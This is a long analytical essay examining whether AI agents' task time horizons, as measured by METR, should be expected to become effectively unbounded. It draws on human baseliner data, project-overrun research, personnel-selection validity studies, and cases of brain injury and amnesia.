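Claude's horizon shrinks by a factor of about 12 billion, and Claude drops from first place to second. Claude itself has not changed, and its 50% horizon by METR's measure is 4 hours 49 minutes in both cases. The analyst warned against reading much into the 444 billion figure, because at that length both curves give a chance of success of only a few in a million.

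Claude had caught up at every practical task length when compared with one set of people, but fell behind after 36 minutes when compared with another set that seems at least as plausible. This swing shows how little we can learn from METR's data about human reliability on long tasks. A relative horizon depends on the difference between the human and AI slopes, so when they are close, a modest change in the human slope can change the result completely. The human slope depends heavily on the longest tasks, where METR has few human attempts and some baseliners gave up for reasons unrelated to ability. Paying people well to attempt longer tasks would probably reduce this uncertainty more than testing more AI models.

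An infinite relative horizon is also a weaker achievement than an unlimited horizon, because it means only that the AI never does worse than people. If we extend the baseliners' curve, they would complete about 7% of month-long tasks. An AI that completed 8% would be ahead of them at that length but still too unreliable for most employers to give it a month's work.

The two measures can also follow different trends. The analyst found that relative horizons had doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizons doubled every seven months over the same period. A curve that reaches infinity on a definite date fitted the relative horizons better, and an ordinary exponential fitted METR's. These results were based on few models and changed depending on which ones were included.

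### What survives

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) still includes the argument. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of all lengths, so the trend should at some point shoot to infinity, but it adds that this is confusing and depends on how one interprets horizons. With that qualification, part of the argument holds up. Someone who expects AI to beat people at essentially everything by some date, and who measures horizons relative to people or by Lifland's definition, should expect horizons to eventually grow faster than any exponential. This doesn't follow if horizons are measured with METR's fixed pass mark.

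Even where the argument works, it doesn't give a date or a starting level for the speedup. Doubling times might already be getting shorter, or they might stay the same for years before they shorten, perhaps because of a new training method. Both possibilities fit the definition, but they lead to very different forecasts.

Lifland thinks a sudden jump from steady exponential growth to infinity would be weird. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about how AI develops and doesn't follow from the meaning of "human-level".

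Measurements may not settle the question in time either. To measure a horizon of a given length, METR needs many tasks of about that length, and longer tasks are more expensive to build and time. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were heading towards infinity or still growing at a steady exponential rate.

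## The case that people have limits too

Critics of the analogy can point to the 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours that Kwa and colleagues calculated for their baseliners. If skilled programmers in general had the same horizon, they would reach their limit well before the end of a working day, and the argument from human project length would fail at its first step. METR thinks the figure is too low and has good reasons. But critics can also point out that long projects in the real world often go wrong.

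### Why the baseliners scored so low

Most of the human data come from HCAST, the part of METR's original suite with 97 tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. Of about 460 attempts, 286 were successes that METR could use. The rest were failures or attempts that METR discarded for problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. On a separate set of tasks lasting a few seconds each, METR's staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. People did worse as tasks got longer, and many of the longer tasks had success rates below 50%.

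*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, which compared AI horizons with human ones, gives the parameters of METR's curve for the baseliners, and these imply an 80% horizon of only about 8 minutes. Experienced professionals don't normally fail one in five eight-minute jobs, so the test itself probably made the tasks harder. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

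METR gives the same explanation here as for failed attempts in general: boredom, missing expertise and pay that rewarded giving up. A small side experiment shows how much expertise matters. METR asked outside baseliners to fix problems in its own software. A staff member who maintained the code fixed one problem in 20 minutes. A baseliner spent 113 minutes on the same problem, and the solution still needed changes before METR could use it. Some baseliners had to look up basic tools and statistical terms that the maintainers used every day.

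*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that METR mostly stopped baseliners after eight hours, which can make tasks look shorter than they are.

Suppose half of all programmers would finish a task within eight hours and the other half would finish it later. With an eight-hour limit, the slower half fails, and METR calculates the task's length from the faster half alone. If people's times typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis seems to imply, the geometric mean for the faster half is only about 4 hours. METR would record a four-hour task with a 50% success rate, so people who never fail if they have enough time would appear to have a horizon of about 4 hours.

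That accounts for part of the gap between the eight hours METR expected and the 1.5 it found. Quitting and missing expertise could account for the rest, but METR hasn't measured how much each contributes. AI Futures Project may be right that people stopped because the tasks were artificial and the pay was limited, but we still don't know how often they would have succeeded if they had kept going.

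Better data would be expensive. In a reply to the task contributor, one of the METR paper's authors said that baselining had already cost over $150,000. Baseliners worked about 2,500 hours, so METR paid roughly $60 an hour. At that rate, one attempt at a month-long task would cost about $10,000, and four attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $1.2 million.

When a task has no successful attempts, METR has to estimate how long it takes, and some of the estimates are odd. METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. No baseliner had completed the task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by the contributor's own tester, and it paid both the contributor and the tester more if that number was higher.

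### People decline more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts

Although the baseliners scored badly, the shape of their curve may favour people. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) compared AI agents' results with those expected from a constant failure rate, the simplest case in the worked model of the threshold. An agent's 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord found that this model fitted the AI results about as well as METR's formula, even though it has one adjustable number per agent and METR's has two.

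The baseliners don't fit the model as well. If people had a constant failure rate and a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours, they would complete 25% of three-hour tasks, 6% of six-hour tasks and 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. The baseliners still succeeded more than 20% of the time on the longest tasks. Ord's essay predicts 12.5% for six-hour tasks and 6.25% for 12-hour tasks, but those are arithmetic errors, and correcting them widens the gap between the model and the baseliners' results.

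Ord offers two explanations. People may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes, so a mistake in the second hour needn't ruin the work in the eighth. Or the curve may mix people of different ability. Each person could have a constant failure rate, but the weaker ones would tend to fail sooner, so those who succeed on long tasks would mostly be the stronger ones.

It is easy to find a mixture that gives nearly the same results as METR's curve. Suppose half of the baseliners have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of 12 hours, and that nobody ever recovers from a serious mistake:

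| Task length | Everyone has a half-life of 1.5 hours | METR's curve for baseliners | Mixture of two groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| 3 hours | 25% | 42% | 43% |
| 6 hours | 6% | 33% | 35% |
| 12 hours | 0.4% | 25% | 25% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | practically zero | 7% | 0.003% |

The last two columns are almost the same up to 12 hours and separate only at lengths that METR has never tested on people. If the baseliners recovered from errors, they have the ability that supporters of the threshold claim think will free AI agents from limits on length. If the mixture is right, even the stronger group's chance of success halves every 12 hours, and that group would almost never complete a month's work of this kind.

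Ord points out that each AI curve describes a single model, so differences in ability can't flatten it. Differences between tasks can flatten the curves for both people and AI, because some tasks are riskier per hour than others.

METR's procedure may also have flattened the human curve. METR can time a task only if somebody finishes it. Nguyen and Fithian say that each task typically got four attempts, in which case any task with a measured time must have a success rate of at least 25%. Only tasks with estimated lengths can bring the average below that, so this rule may partly explain the success rate of about 20% on the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler suspected that METR also gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, but couldn't check this and asked METR for the data.

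I would therefore put little weight on the human curve as evidence that people recover well from errors.

Even if we accept the curve as it stands, it shows people's success rate declining slowly, with no sign of levelling off. Extending it to longer tasks is also a problem because METR's longer tasks tend to be harder. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* suggests that a month-long task that continued the pattern might be more like proving a tricky theorem than building an ordinary piece of software. Few programmers would expect to prove such a theorem, whatever their stamina.

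A commenter on the same analysis asked what it would mean for an employee to have a 50% chance of succeeding at year-long tasks, and whether the employee would still fail if given ten years. In METR's tests, an attempt ends when the baseliner submits an answer, gives up or runs out of time, but outside such tests, people who miss a deadline usually keep working.

### How large projects turn out

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. It compares the final cost with the estimate in the final business case for 4,677 of them. The median project came in almost exactly at its estimate, and about as many projects finished under their estimates as over them.

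The average cost, however, was 1.8 times the estimate, because a minority of projects went badly wrong. For 495 of them, about one in ten, the cost more than doubled. Above that point, the share of projects that exceed x times their estimate is roughly:

(x/2)^−1.3

By this formula, about one in eight of the projects that double in cost will go on to exceed ten times the estimate. The actual share was higher. The worst overrun was on a small job to customise workflow software, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000, so even small projects can far exceed their budgets.

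These figures don't show how often people complete large IT projects, because the sample contains only finished projects. Organisations rarely record how cancelled projects would have turned out. If a fifth of all projects had been cancelled and half of the rest had stayed within their estimates, only 40% of all projects would have been finished within their estimates. The companies in the sample may also have been better than average at managing projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for data and 29 agreed, and they suspect that firms willing to share their records manage projects better.

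A team that finishes over budget was still able to do the work. The engineers may have made mistakes, the client may have asked for more features, or the original estimate may have been unrealistic, and the cost figures don't show which.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose a cause for the extreme cases. The parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one part can force changes in others, which cause further changes. Their computer simulation of this process produced the same kind of distribution, with many small overruns and a few enormous ones.

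This is evidence against the idea that a programmer can build a system ten times the size just by repeating the same steps more often. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, while one with 100 parts has 4,950. Good engineers keep most parts separate so that few of these pairs can interfere, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite research suggesting that this reduces risk. But someone has to design the system that way, and a programmer could do excellent work for a day without needing to know how.

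The record for very large projects is worse. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) covers projects that typically cost $1 billion or more, such as railways, dams and airports. Nine out of ten go over budget. Rail projects cost 45% more than planned on average and attract about half the expected passengers. Early results from an Oxford study suggested that dams take 45% longer than planned.

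Flyvbjerg also reports that, among major construction projects, each extra year between the decision to build and completion is associated with an additional 4.64 percentage points of cost overrun. A ten-year project would therefore overrun by about 23 percentage points more than a five-year one. The overrun grows gradually, with no length at which projects suddenly become impossible. Part of the correlation must arise because projects in trouble take longer, and delays count toward the duration.

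*Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) cites a study by Merrow of 318 industrial megaprojects. The vast majority were arguably failures when judged by cost, schedule and the benefits they delivered once in operation. Critics of judging projects this way argue that megaprojects need decades to show their value and that they benefit people other than investors.

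Whether the Channel Tunnel succeeded depends on what the task was. The engineers dug a working tunnel under the sea, and Flyvbjerg describes the train service as fast and convenient. But if the task was to build a tunnel that paid for itself, the engineers and planners failed. Construction cost 80% more than planned, revenue was half the forecast, and the private investors lost heavily.

Overruns also depend on how accurate the forecasts were. Sponsors tend to approve the projects that look cheapest and most useful, and a project can look that way because someone has underestimated its cost. So even perfect builders would exceed many of their budgets. Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the unfittest", because the worst projects get built instead of the best.

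Cancelled projects come closer to what METR means by failure. But a company may stop a software project because the program doesn't work, because a new manager has other plans or because the money has run out, and only the first reason is evidence of a limit on what the programmers could do.

Doctoral study is a closer comparison in some ways. One person does most of the work, it takes years, examiners apply a standard at the end, and the university records who started. But a student who leaves for a better-paid job may have been able to finish, and the completion rate doesn't distinguish that student from one who got stuck. We would need to know why students left before treating the rate as a measure of ability.

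### Who gets the long projects

Supporters of the analogy can reply that employers constantly give competent people year-long projects, and that these projects usually succeed. But employers tend to pick people who have already done well on shorter projects, so competent people in general may not succeed as often.

Imagine 1,000 engineers who are all good at a day's work. 300 of them would complete a year-long project 90% of the time, and the other 700 only 20%. If all of them took on such a project, 41% would succeed.

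Now suppose their employer first gives them a trial project lasting several months, which 90% of the stronger group and 20% of the weaker group pass. Of the 410 who pass, about 66% would complete a year-long project. After a second trial with the same pass rates, 271 engineers remain, and about 83% of them would complete the year-long project. Someone who saw only those 271 could easily conclude that engineers who do good daily work can nearly always complete a year-long project, although most of the original 1,000 could not.

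How much this selection matters depends on what employers select for. If they chose people only for the quality of their daily work, and those people then did well on year-long projects, that would support the analogy. If they relied on how people had handled earlier long projects, that would suggest that the ability to do long work is at least partly separate from the ability to do good daily work. Employers probably use both, along with references and personal impressions. A fair test would give year-long projects to people chosen only for their work over a few days, and include everyone who started in the results.

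Flyvbjerg notes that the planners and managers of megaprojects keep changing during these long projects, so a ten-year project may have had five managers who each stayed for two years. Its completion shows that an organisation can finish a long project with successive teams, but not that any one of those people could have kept the work on course for a decade.

### When the project changes along the way

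People also change their goals during a project. Flyvbjerg lists large changes in scope or ambition as typical of megaprojects, and smaller projects change too. A team might set out to build a payroll system for 12 countries, discover that three of them have unusual tax rules, and launch it in the other nine. Their manager may well call that a success, but the team would have failed if METR had set the original plan as a task with an automatic test at the end.

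Changing the plan can be a sign of competence. A good engineer who learns in the fourth month that nobody wants a feature should stop building it. But these changes make human success rates hard to compare with those of AI agents, which usually have to meet a standard set in advance. To compare them fairly, we would have to hold people to their original plans or let agents negotiate new ones.

People also don't always adapt when they should. Flyvbjerg describes sponsors who commit to one design too early and then keep putting money into it. Their projects "fail slow", and some are recorded as completed.

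### What "effectively unbounded" can mean for people

The evidence doesn't support a strict reading of the phrase, which would mean that competent people succeed just as often at a ten-year project as at a one-month project. METR's baseliners did worse on longer tasks, and longer construction projects go further over budget, though neither result is a clean measure of ability.

A weaker reading fits much better. Competent people don't seem to reach a project length beyond which more time stops helping. If a project takes longer than planned, they can usually keep making progress, and they often finish something worthwhile, though it may be late, cost more and differ from the original plan. This reading is close to Lifland's preferred definition of task length, which is based on an imagined person who always finishes eventually. It applies to people with plenty of time and a flexible goal,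 so it implies little about how often they would meet a fixed standard by a deadline.

A reader of AI Futures Project's blog suggested a practical human limit of around five years, because many institutions have settled on periods of about that length, such as political terms, degree programmes and the development of new car models. The reader admitted that development times vary from months for clothes to decades for planes. Those periods also have other explanations. For instance, voters want a chance to remove even leaders who are good at long-term planning.

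A limit of that size would be easy to overlook. Suppose competent people complete 90% of month-long projects, and each doubling of length multiplies their chance of success by 0.9. They would complete about 62% of year-long projects and 43% of ten-year projects, and their 50% horizon would be about four years. An employer who never assigned anything longer than a year might reasonably say that length was not what limited these people.

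These numbers are invented, but they show that a much weaker claim about people could still matter for AI. An agent with the same record would have a better than even chance of finishing most year-long projects. Its horizon would become infinite only if its success rate stopped falling beyond some project length, and neither METR's baseliners nor the records of large projects show this happening for people.

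## The case that the human pattern does not carry over to AI

Even if competent people could work at any length, it wouldn't follow that competent machines can. Hiring shows how the two might differ.

Some employers offer an applicant a job that may last for years after a week's trial, presumably because performance during that week helps predict performance over the years. One critic of the threshold claim, writing online, accepts that this method works for people but points out that it has already failed for AI. Models could pass the work trials for many jobs when they could do far fewer of the jobs themselves. They also did well on short intelligence tests without being correspondingly useful at work.

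The critic gave no figures, and agents have improved since. But if performance on short and long tasks were as closely linked in AI as it seems to be in people, AI should have become able to do the jobs at about the time it began passing the trials.

### What a trial leaves untested

An employer uses a trial to choose between applicants, so the trial only needs to test how they differ. Nearly all applicants can remember what they decided last month, learn the job as they do it, and see some reason to keep it, so a trial can work well without testing any of this.

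Suppose a year-long job requires a skill, which the trial tests, and a capacity for sustained work, which it doesn't. Half of 1,000 human applicants have the skill, and 98% have the capacity. Half of 1,000 AI agents also have the skill, but only 5% have the capacity. If skill and capacity are unrelated within each group, the results are:

| | People | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the trial | 500 | 500 |
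| Have the capacity for sustained work | 980 | 50 |
| Can do the job | 490 | 25 |
| Share of those passing who can do the job | 98% | 5% |
| Correlation between passing and being able to do the job | 0.98 | 0.16 |

A correlation of 1 means that two things always go together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The same trial measures the skill perfectly in both people and agents, but it predicts performance very well for the people and poorly for the agents.

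The human results would also mislead anyone trying to work out what the job requires. Nobody can do the job without the capacity for sustained work, but only 20 of the people lack that capacity, so its correlation with being able to do the job is just 0.14 and it looks almost irrelevant.

Psychologists have a formal condition for using one test on two groups, called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it to AI. They start from a standard model of a test score:

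X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score, ξ is the trait the test is supposed to measure, and λ is how strongly the trait affects the score. The baseline α is the same for everyone in a group, and ε is random error. The test is invariant if people and AI systems with the same amount of the trait would get the same distribution of scores. Otherwise, equal scores don't imply equal amounts of the trait. For example, a model trained on thousands of similar exercises might have a high α and pass a work trial with little of the ability a human applicant would need.

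Sühr and colleagues compare the mistake to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

Some evidence suggests that human tests can fail in this way. Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models*, gave models psychological tests of sexism, racism and moral attitudes, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour on related tasks. Most models answered about as consistently as people do. But their scores had negative or only weakly positive correlations with their behaviour, and the models that behaved in the most sexist or racist ways tended to score lowest for sexism or racism.

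This is only loosely relevant to work trials, which require a model to do some of the work. A model can give acceptable answers about its attitudes without behaving accordingly.

### How well trials predict people's work

Personnel psychologists have studied the human side of the argument for about a century. They measure a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance on the job.

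*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of this research. Work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, such as repairing faulty electric motors, had a validity of 0.54, and tests of general mental ability had a validity of 0.51. The closest method to a long work trial was the job tryout, in which an employer hires people with little screening and decides after six to eight months whether to keep them. Its validity was 0.44, so months of observation seemed to predict no better than a test.

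Later estimates are lower. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, which sets out revised figures they first published a year earlier. If an employer hires only high scorers, researchers can't see how low scorers would have performed. This makes the test look less useful than it is, so researchers adjust the correlation between scores and performance upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen by other means. Most of these studies needed little adjustment, yet researchers had often applied a large one to all of them.

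Schmidt and Hunter could not make this adjustment for work samples, so the fall in that figure probably comes mainly from newer data.

The table also gives, for each validity, the chance that an applicant who scores in the top half will perform in the top half. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the validity. Choosing at random would give 50%.

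| Hiring method | Validity, 1998 | Later estimate | Chance, 1998 | Chance, later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 67% | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 68% | 61% |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31, since updated to 0.23 | 67% | 60%, then 57% |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | none given | 65% | – |

Employers can do better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every combination of up to five common methods and got 0.47 with the new figures, slightly below the 0.51 from the old ones.

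In people, performance in a short trial is therefore moderately linked to long-term performance. But most of the studies measured long-term performance by supervisors' ratings, and a welder can earn high ratings for years by doing hundreds of short jobs well. The research doesn't record how many people who did well in a trial went on to complete a year-long project.

One older result is more favorable to the analogy. Schmidt and Hunter reported that mental ability had a validity of 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs, but only 0.23 in completely unskilled ones. Complex jobs probably involve more long projects, so this is roughly what we would expect if general competence enabled people to complete them. The figures predate the correction and are probably too high, but the difference between the job types may well be real.

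Employers can trust trials that predict only modestly because validity measures how well a method ranks applicants, and even a low-ranked applicant can usually do the job to some extent. In professional and managerial jobs, Schmidt and Hunter put the standard deviation of output at 48% of the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker who does worse than 84% of colleagues still produces about half as much as the average worker. An employer who chooses badly will probably get somebody slow or careless, but rarely somebody who forgets the purpose of a project a few months into it.

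Much of an employer's confidence comes from traits that applicants share, which a validity coefficient doesn't measure. Nobody can assume that an AI agent has those traits, even if it has passed the same trial.

### People who pass the tests and fail the errands

A few people lack something that the rest of us share. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three patients with injuries to the prefrontal region, at the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two also did well on a range of standard tests for frontal-lobe damage.

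Shallice and Burgess gave them two less structured tests. In one, the patients had 15 minutes to divide among six simple tasks. They could switch whenever they liked, subject to a few rules about order and timing. In the other, the patients ran errands in a London shopping street, where they had to buy things such as a brown loaf and find information to write on a postcard, while spending as little money as possible. Nine people without brain injuries did the errands for comparison.

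All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests, though each task was easy on its own. They typically spent too long on one task and neglected the others. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention, such as moving on to the next task, but could not recall it later unless something in front of them prompted it.

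Later studies used more patients. Alderman, Burgess and colleagues (2003), in *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*, found that a simpler set of errands still distinguished neurological patients from healthy people after adjusting for IQ. Tranel and colleagues, in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, gave patients 11 tasks in a shopping mall, including buying six items and finding four pieces of information. The nine patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal region made more errors than healthy people and than patients with damage outside the prefrontal region, although the patient groups scored similarly on standard tests.

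Tranel and colleagues also used a version of the six-task test, on which the groups did not differ reliably. They mention a common explanation for why such patients do well in the laboratory, which is that the examiner provides the structure by telling them what to do, when to start and when to stop. In a shopping mall, patients have to decide these things themselves.

The original errand tests, which are sometimes taken as evidence about long tasks, lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, often less than a full intelligence test. The patients struggled because they had to organise the time themselves, and length alone would not have exposed this difficulty. Long projects usually require more self-organisation, which may be one reason length and difficulty tend to go together.

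*Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that the patients had lost a single skill for managing extended work, like the meta-skills that AI Futures Project describes. The study tested 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain. In one test, the patients imagined that they were applying for a job at a hotel. They had nine minutes to divide evenly among three sorting tasks, none of which they could finish in that time. The clock faced away from them, so they had to remember to check it.

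The patients did much worse than healthy people on this and two other tests, and a loss of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) did not explain the difference. But patients who did badly on one of the three tests did not necessarily do badly on the others, and the damage was in many different places. Smith and colleagues suggest that lifelike tasks combine many mental processes and so can go wrong in many ways. If AI agents are similar, developers may have to fix many separate weaknesses before agents can manage long projects, and progress would be more gradual than the threshold claim implies.

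A person with a brain injury can score high on an intelligence test and still be unable to organise half an hour of shopping. We can't infer from this what AI agents lack. Clear cases are rare, so they hardly affect the correlation between ability and performance in the general population. If they were common, employers would have to test for the problem.

### A week of testing and a week of work

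The job-trial argument also affects how we should read a time horizon. If METR reports that an agent has a one-week horizon, the agent has shown that it can do week-long test tasks, which may be more like a week's work trial than a week in the job.

Work trials and test tasks resemble each other for practical reasons. An applicant doesn't know the company, so the employer has to choose work that a newcomer can understand from written instructions and that someone can grade at the end. METR has the same constraints, because its human baseliners and agents also start without project context.

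Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, discussed this gap when the best agents had horizons of about an hour. People were still writing their own emails, even though most emails take much less than an hour to write and models could already write good ones. To answer an email about a job, for instance, a model would have to know whether the recipient wanted the job and when they were free to talk. To follow up on a conversation, it would have to know what the two people had said. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but recording everybody's conversations would raise serious privacy problems.

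Epoch AI also gave chess as an example of how poorly a horizon can carry over from one kind of work to another. If researchers had measured horizons on chess, they might have concluded that the computers of the early 1990s could handle tasks of hours or days.

Lifland and Jurkovic tried to quantify the difference between test tasks and real work in their April 2025 forecast. They estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, measured by how long the best people with strong incentives would take. Lifland's figure for tasks like METR's, timed with METR's usual baseliners, is ten years, or 20 times as long. Some of that gap exists because the best engineers would finish the same task sooner than a typical baseliner.

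If the same ratio held at shorter lengths, an agent with a measured horizon of a 40-hour week could do only about two hours of real work. To reach a week of real work, its measured horizon would have to grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings. At the 131-day doubling time that METR reported in January 2026, that would take about 19 months. A forecaster who expects horizons to take off at one week could therefore be right about the threshold but predict the takeoff more than a year and a half too early.

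The ratio is a guess and probably varies between kinds of work. In a second model, Lifland and Jurkovic listed separate obstacles that would remain after an agent could do month-long, clearly specified projects with tests provided. They estimated how many months each would take to overcome at the 2024 rate of progress, and forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, did the same:

| Remaining obstacle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
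| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working in a codebase of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialising in an AI company's own work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

These are median estimates from before the recent speed-up, and the forecasters relied heavily on judgement. Measured in months, their estimates differed most for work without clear instructions and tests. Such work is also the closest match to the patients' problem, because the agent has to decide what to do next and whether the work is going well. The long projects that Redwood Research found agents completing in 2026 had results that were easy to check, which gave the agents structure that many real projects lack.

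### From weeks of real work to years

Defenders can accept all this and move the threshold to several weeks of real work. An agent that could do that much would have coped with vague instructions, unfamiliar code and changing priorities. It would probably need only slight changes to do a year's work, since it could treat the year as a series of shorter projects. The critic who raised the job-trial argument finds this reply fairly convincing and thinks horizons may grow faster once agents reach that level. The critic expects that the measured horizon may be several months by then.

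The frontal-lobe cases partly support the reply. The patients' problem showed up within half an hour when nobody organised their work, so an agent with a similar problem would probably not get through several weeks of real work. Real work of moderate length reveals hidden weaknesses much better than a tidy test task of the same length.

A test on month-long projects can miss problems that take longer to appear. An agent might keep track of a month of decisions but not a year's, or learn enough for the first stage of a project and then stop improving. Dividing a long project into short ones doesn't remove the difficulty. Epoch AI points out that if it did, an AI able to do every one-second task could run the whole economy. Somebody has to choose the pieces, pass relevant information between them, and work out which one caused a failure.

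The changes might not be slight either. At a constant failure rate, an agent that completes 80% of week-long projects would almost never complete a year-long one. The reply works only if the agent can later repair the mistakes of a bad week, or if it becomes less likely to fail each week as it gets to know the project.

Researchers could test this by giving agents real projects lasting many months and recording when each attempt goes irreparably wrong. If agents that get through the first few weeks rarely fail afterwards, the defenders are right. If the risk of failure stays about the same from month to month, or rises, then neither a week nor a month of real work is a threshold after which failure becomes rare. The projects would have to be similar in difficulty, and researchers would have to count every attempt, including those abandoned early.

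A second study could test the job-trial argument directly. Researchers would give people and agents the same week-long trial, put those who passed into the same job for six months, and compare the job performance of people and agents with equal trial scores. If the agents did about as well as the people, a trial score would predict about the same performance for both. If the agents did much worse, employers and forecasters would need a different test for AI. The study would need to include agents built in different ways, because ten versions of one model might share the same weakness.

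Researchers could also test how small the necessary changes are. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients did better on the hotel task when they heard an occasional sound meant to remind them of their overall goal. The sound contained no new information about the task. In a similar experiment with AI, researchers could run the same agent on the same long projects with and without periodic prompts to review its plan. If the prompts alone turned most failures into successes, developers could add them to the scaffold in an afternoon.

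The answer may differ between industries. The critic guesses that most projects inside AI companies take less than six months, and that few last much more than a year because the field changes quickly. An agent that could do a few weeks of real work might therefore be close to handling almost everything those companies do, but still far from able to run a ten-year engineering project.

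## Memory: keeping hold of a long project

Suppose an engineer building a payroll system decides in January to store every salary as a whole number of pennies, because an earlier version made rounding errors. When a colleague suggests a simpler format in June, the engineer has to remember the decision and the reason for it. After two weeks on another job, the engineer has to remember how far the work had got and what came next. When tax rates change in April, somebody has to remember to update them without a reminder on the screen. Psychologists call remembering to do something later "prospective memory". The frontal-lobe patients who struggled with errands in London had trouble with this.

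An AI agent starts a project with a great deal of general knowledge but none of the project's history. The model normally stays the same while it works, so the agent can use what it learns about the project only if that information is in its context window or saved elsewhere. People with profound amnesia are in a roughly similar position. Many keep their intelligence and much of their general knowledge but cannot form new lasting memories of facts and events.

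### Working with amnesia

In *Successful life outcome and management of real-world memory demands* (2008), Duff, Wszalek and colleagues describe a woman they call Angie, who suffered a head injury in 1985. Her IQ was 126, but she scored 49 on a general memory index. Both measures have an average of 100. In *Forgotten, but Not Gone*, the science journalist Lemonick reports that she lost her job after the injury but later worked successfully as a project manager for an educational testing company.

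Angie kept extensive notes, colour-coded folders and a heavily annotated calendar, and recorded things in more than one place. In meetings she asked her staff to report on their projects one at a time, wrote down what they said and repeated it back to them. Her staff took this for an open style of leadership.

She could tell people that she managed projects but not what kind of projects they were. She thought one colleague would betray her but couldn't explain how she had come to think so. Through long practice she learned to drive from home to the supermarket and to the children's schools, but she couldn't get from the supermarket to a school, and if she met a detour she had to go home. She found it exhausting to hide her difficulties and retired early.

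Her career shows that an intelligent person can do skilled work for years with hardly any memory of it. But her staff remembered their own projects and could presumably correct her, so her career is weaker evidence of how she would have managed a long project alone. Duff and colleagues also call her case unique in the literature.

Other patients have done much worse. Lonni Sue Johnson, an artist who lost her memory after encephalitis, checks a written schedule several times an hour, but according to Lemonick she still can't live independently and can devise strategies for only the simplest problems. Sousa (2017), in *Rehabilitation in severe memory deficit*, describes a patient who recalled more after a programme that included memory aids and repeated tasks, but still needed constant monitoring by other people. There is no evidence that Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., used diaries or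 reminders. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* suggests that he may have found his own notes hard to write and, later, to understand.

Amnesia can also affect planning. Kent Cochrane lost almost all memory of past events after a motorcycle accident, though *Memory as Social Glue* describes his intellect, working memory and executive function as intact. He could not describe what he would do in a week's time in any more detail than what he had done a week earlier, and a diary would not give him the ability to imagine future situations richly. Morris Moscovitch, a psychologist, told Lemonick that people who imagine situations more richly are better at solving practical problems, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood.

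Cochrane's brain damage was widespread, so his difficulties may not all come from memory loss. AI agents also may not share these difficulties, because they can write detailed plans for projects they have just been told about.

### Passing work on every ten minutes

Researchers can put healthy people in a similar position by making them take over work they have never seen. The programmer Buck Shlegeris proposed a game of this kind, relay programming, on the blog bshlgrs (2017). The example puzzle was to find the smallest cube number for which exactly five arrangements of the digits are also cubes. Shlegeris expected to make little progress on it in ten minutes, but was 75% confident of solving it in five hours. The game would test whether 30 strangers, working one after another for ten minutes each, could solve it in the same total time.

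Ought, a research nonprofit, ran an experiment from September to November 2018 and described it in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to somebody who had seen none of the earlier work. The players solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. An organiser later said the groups had found the problems hard, possibly because of the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

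One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything tried so far but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took up the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Bugs were harder to hand over because finding one often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

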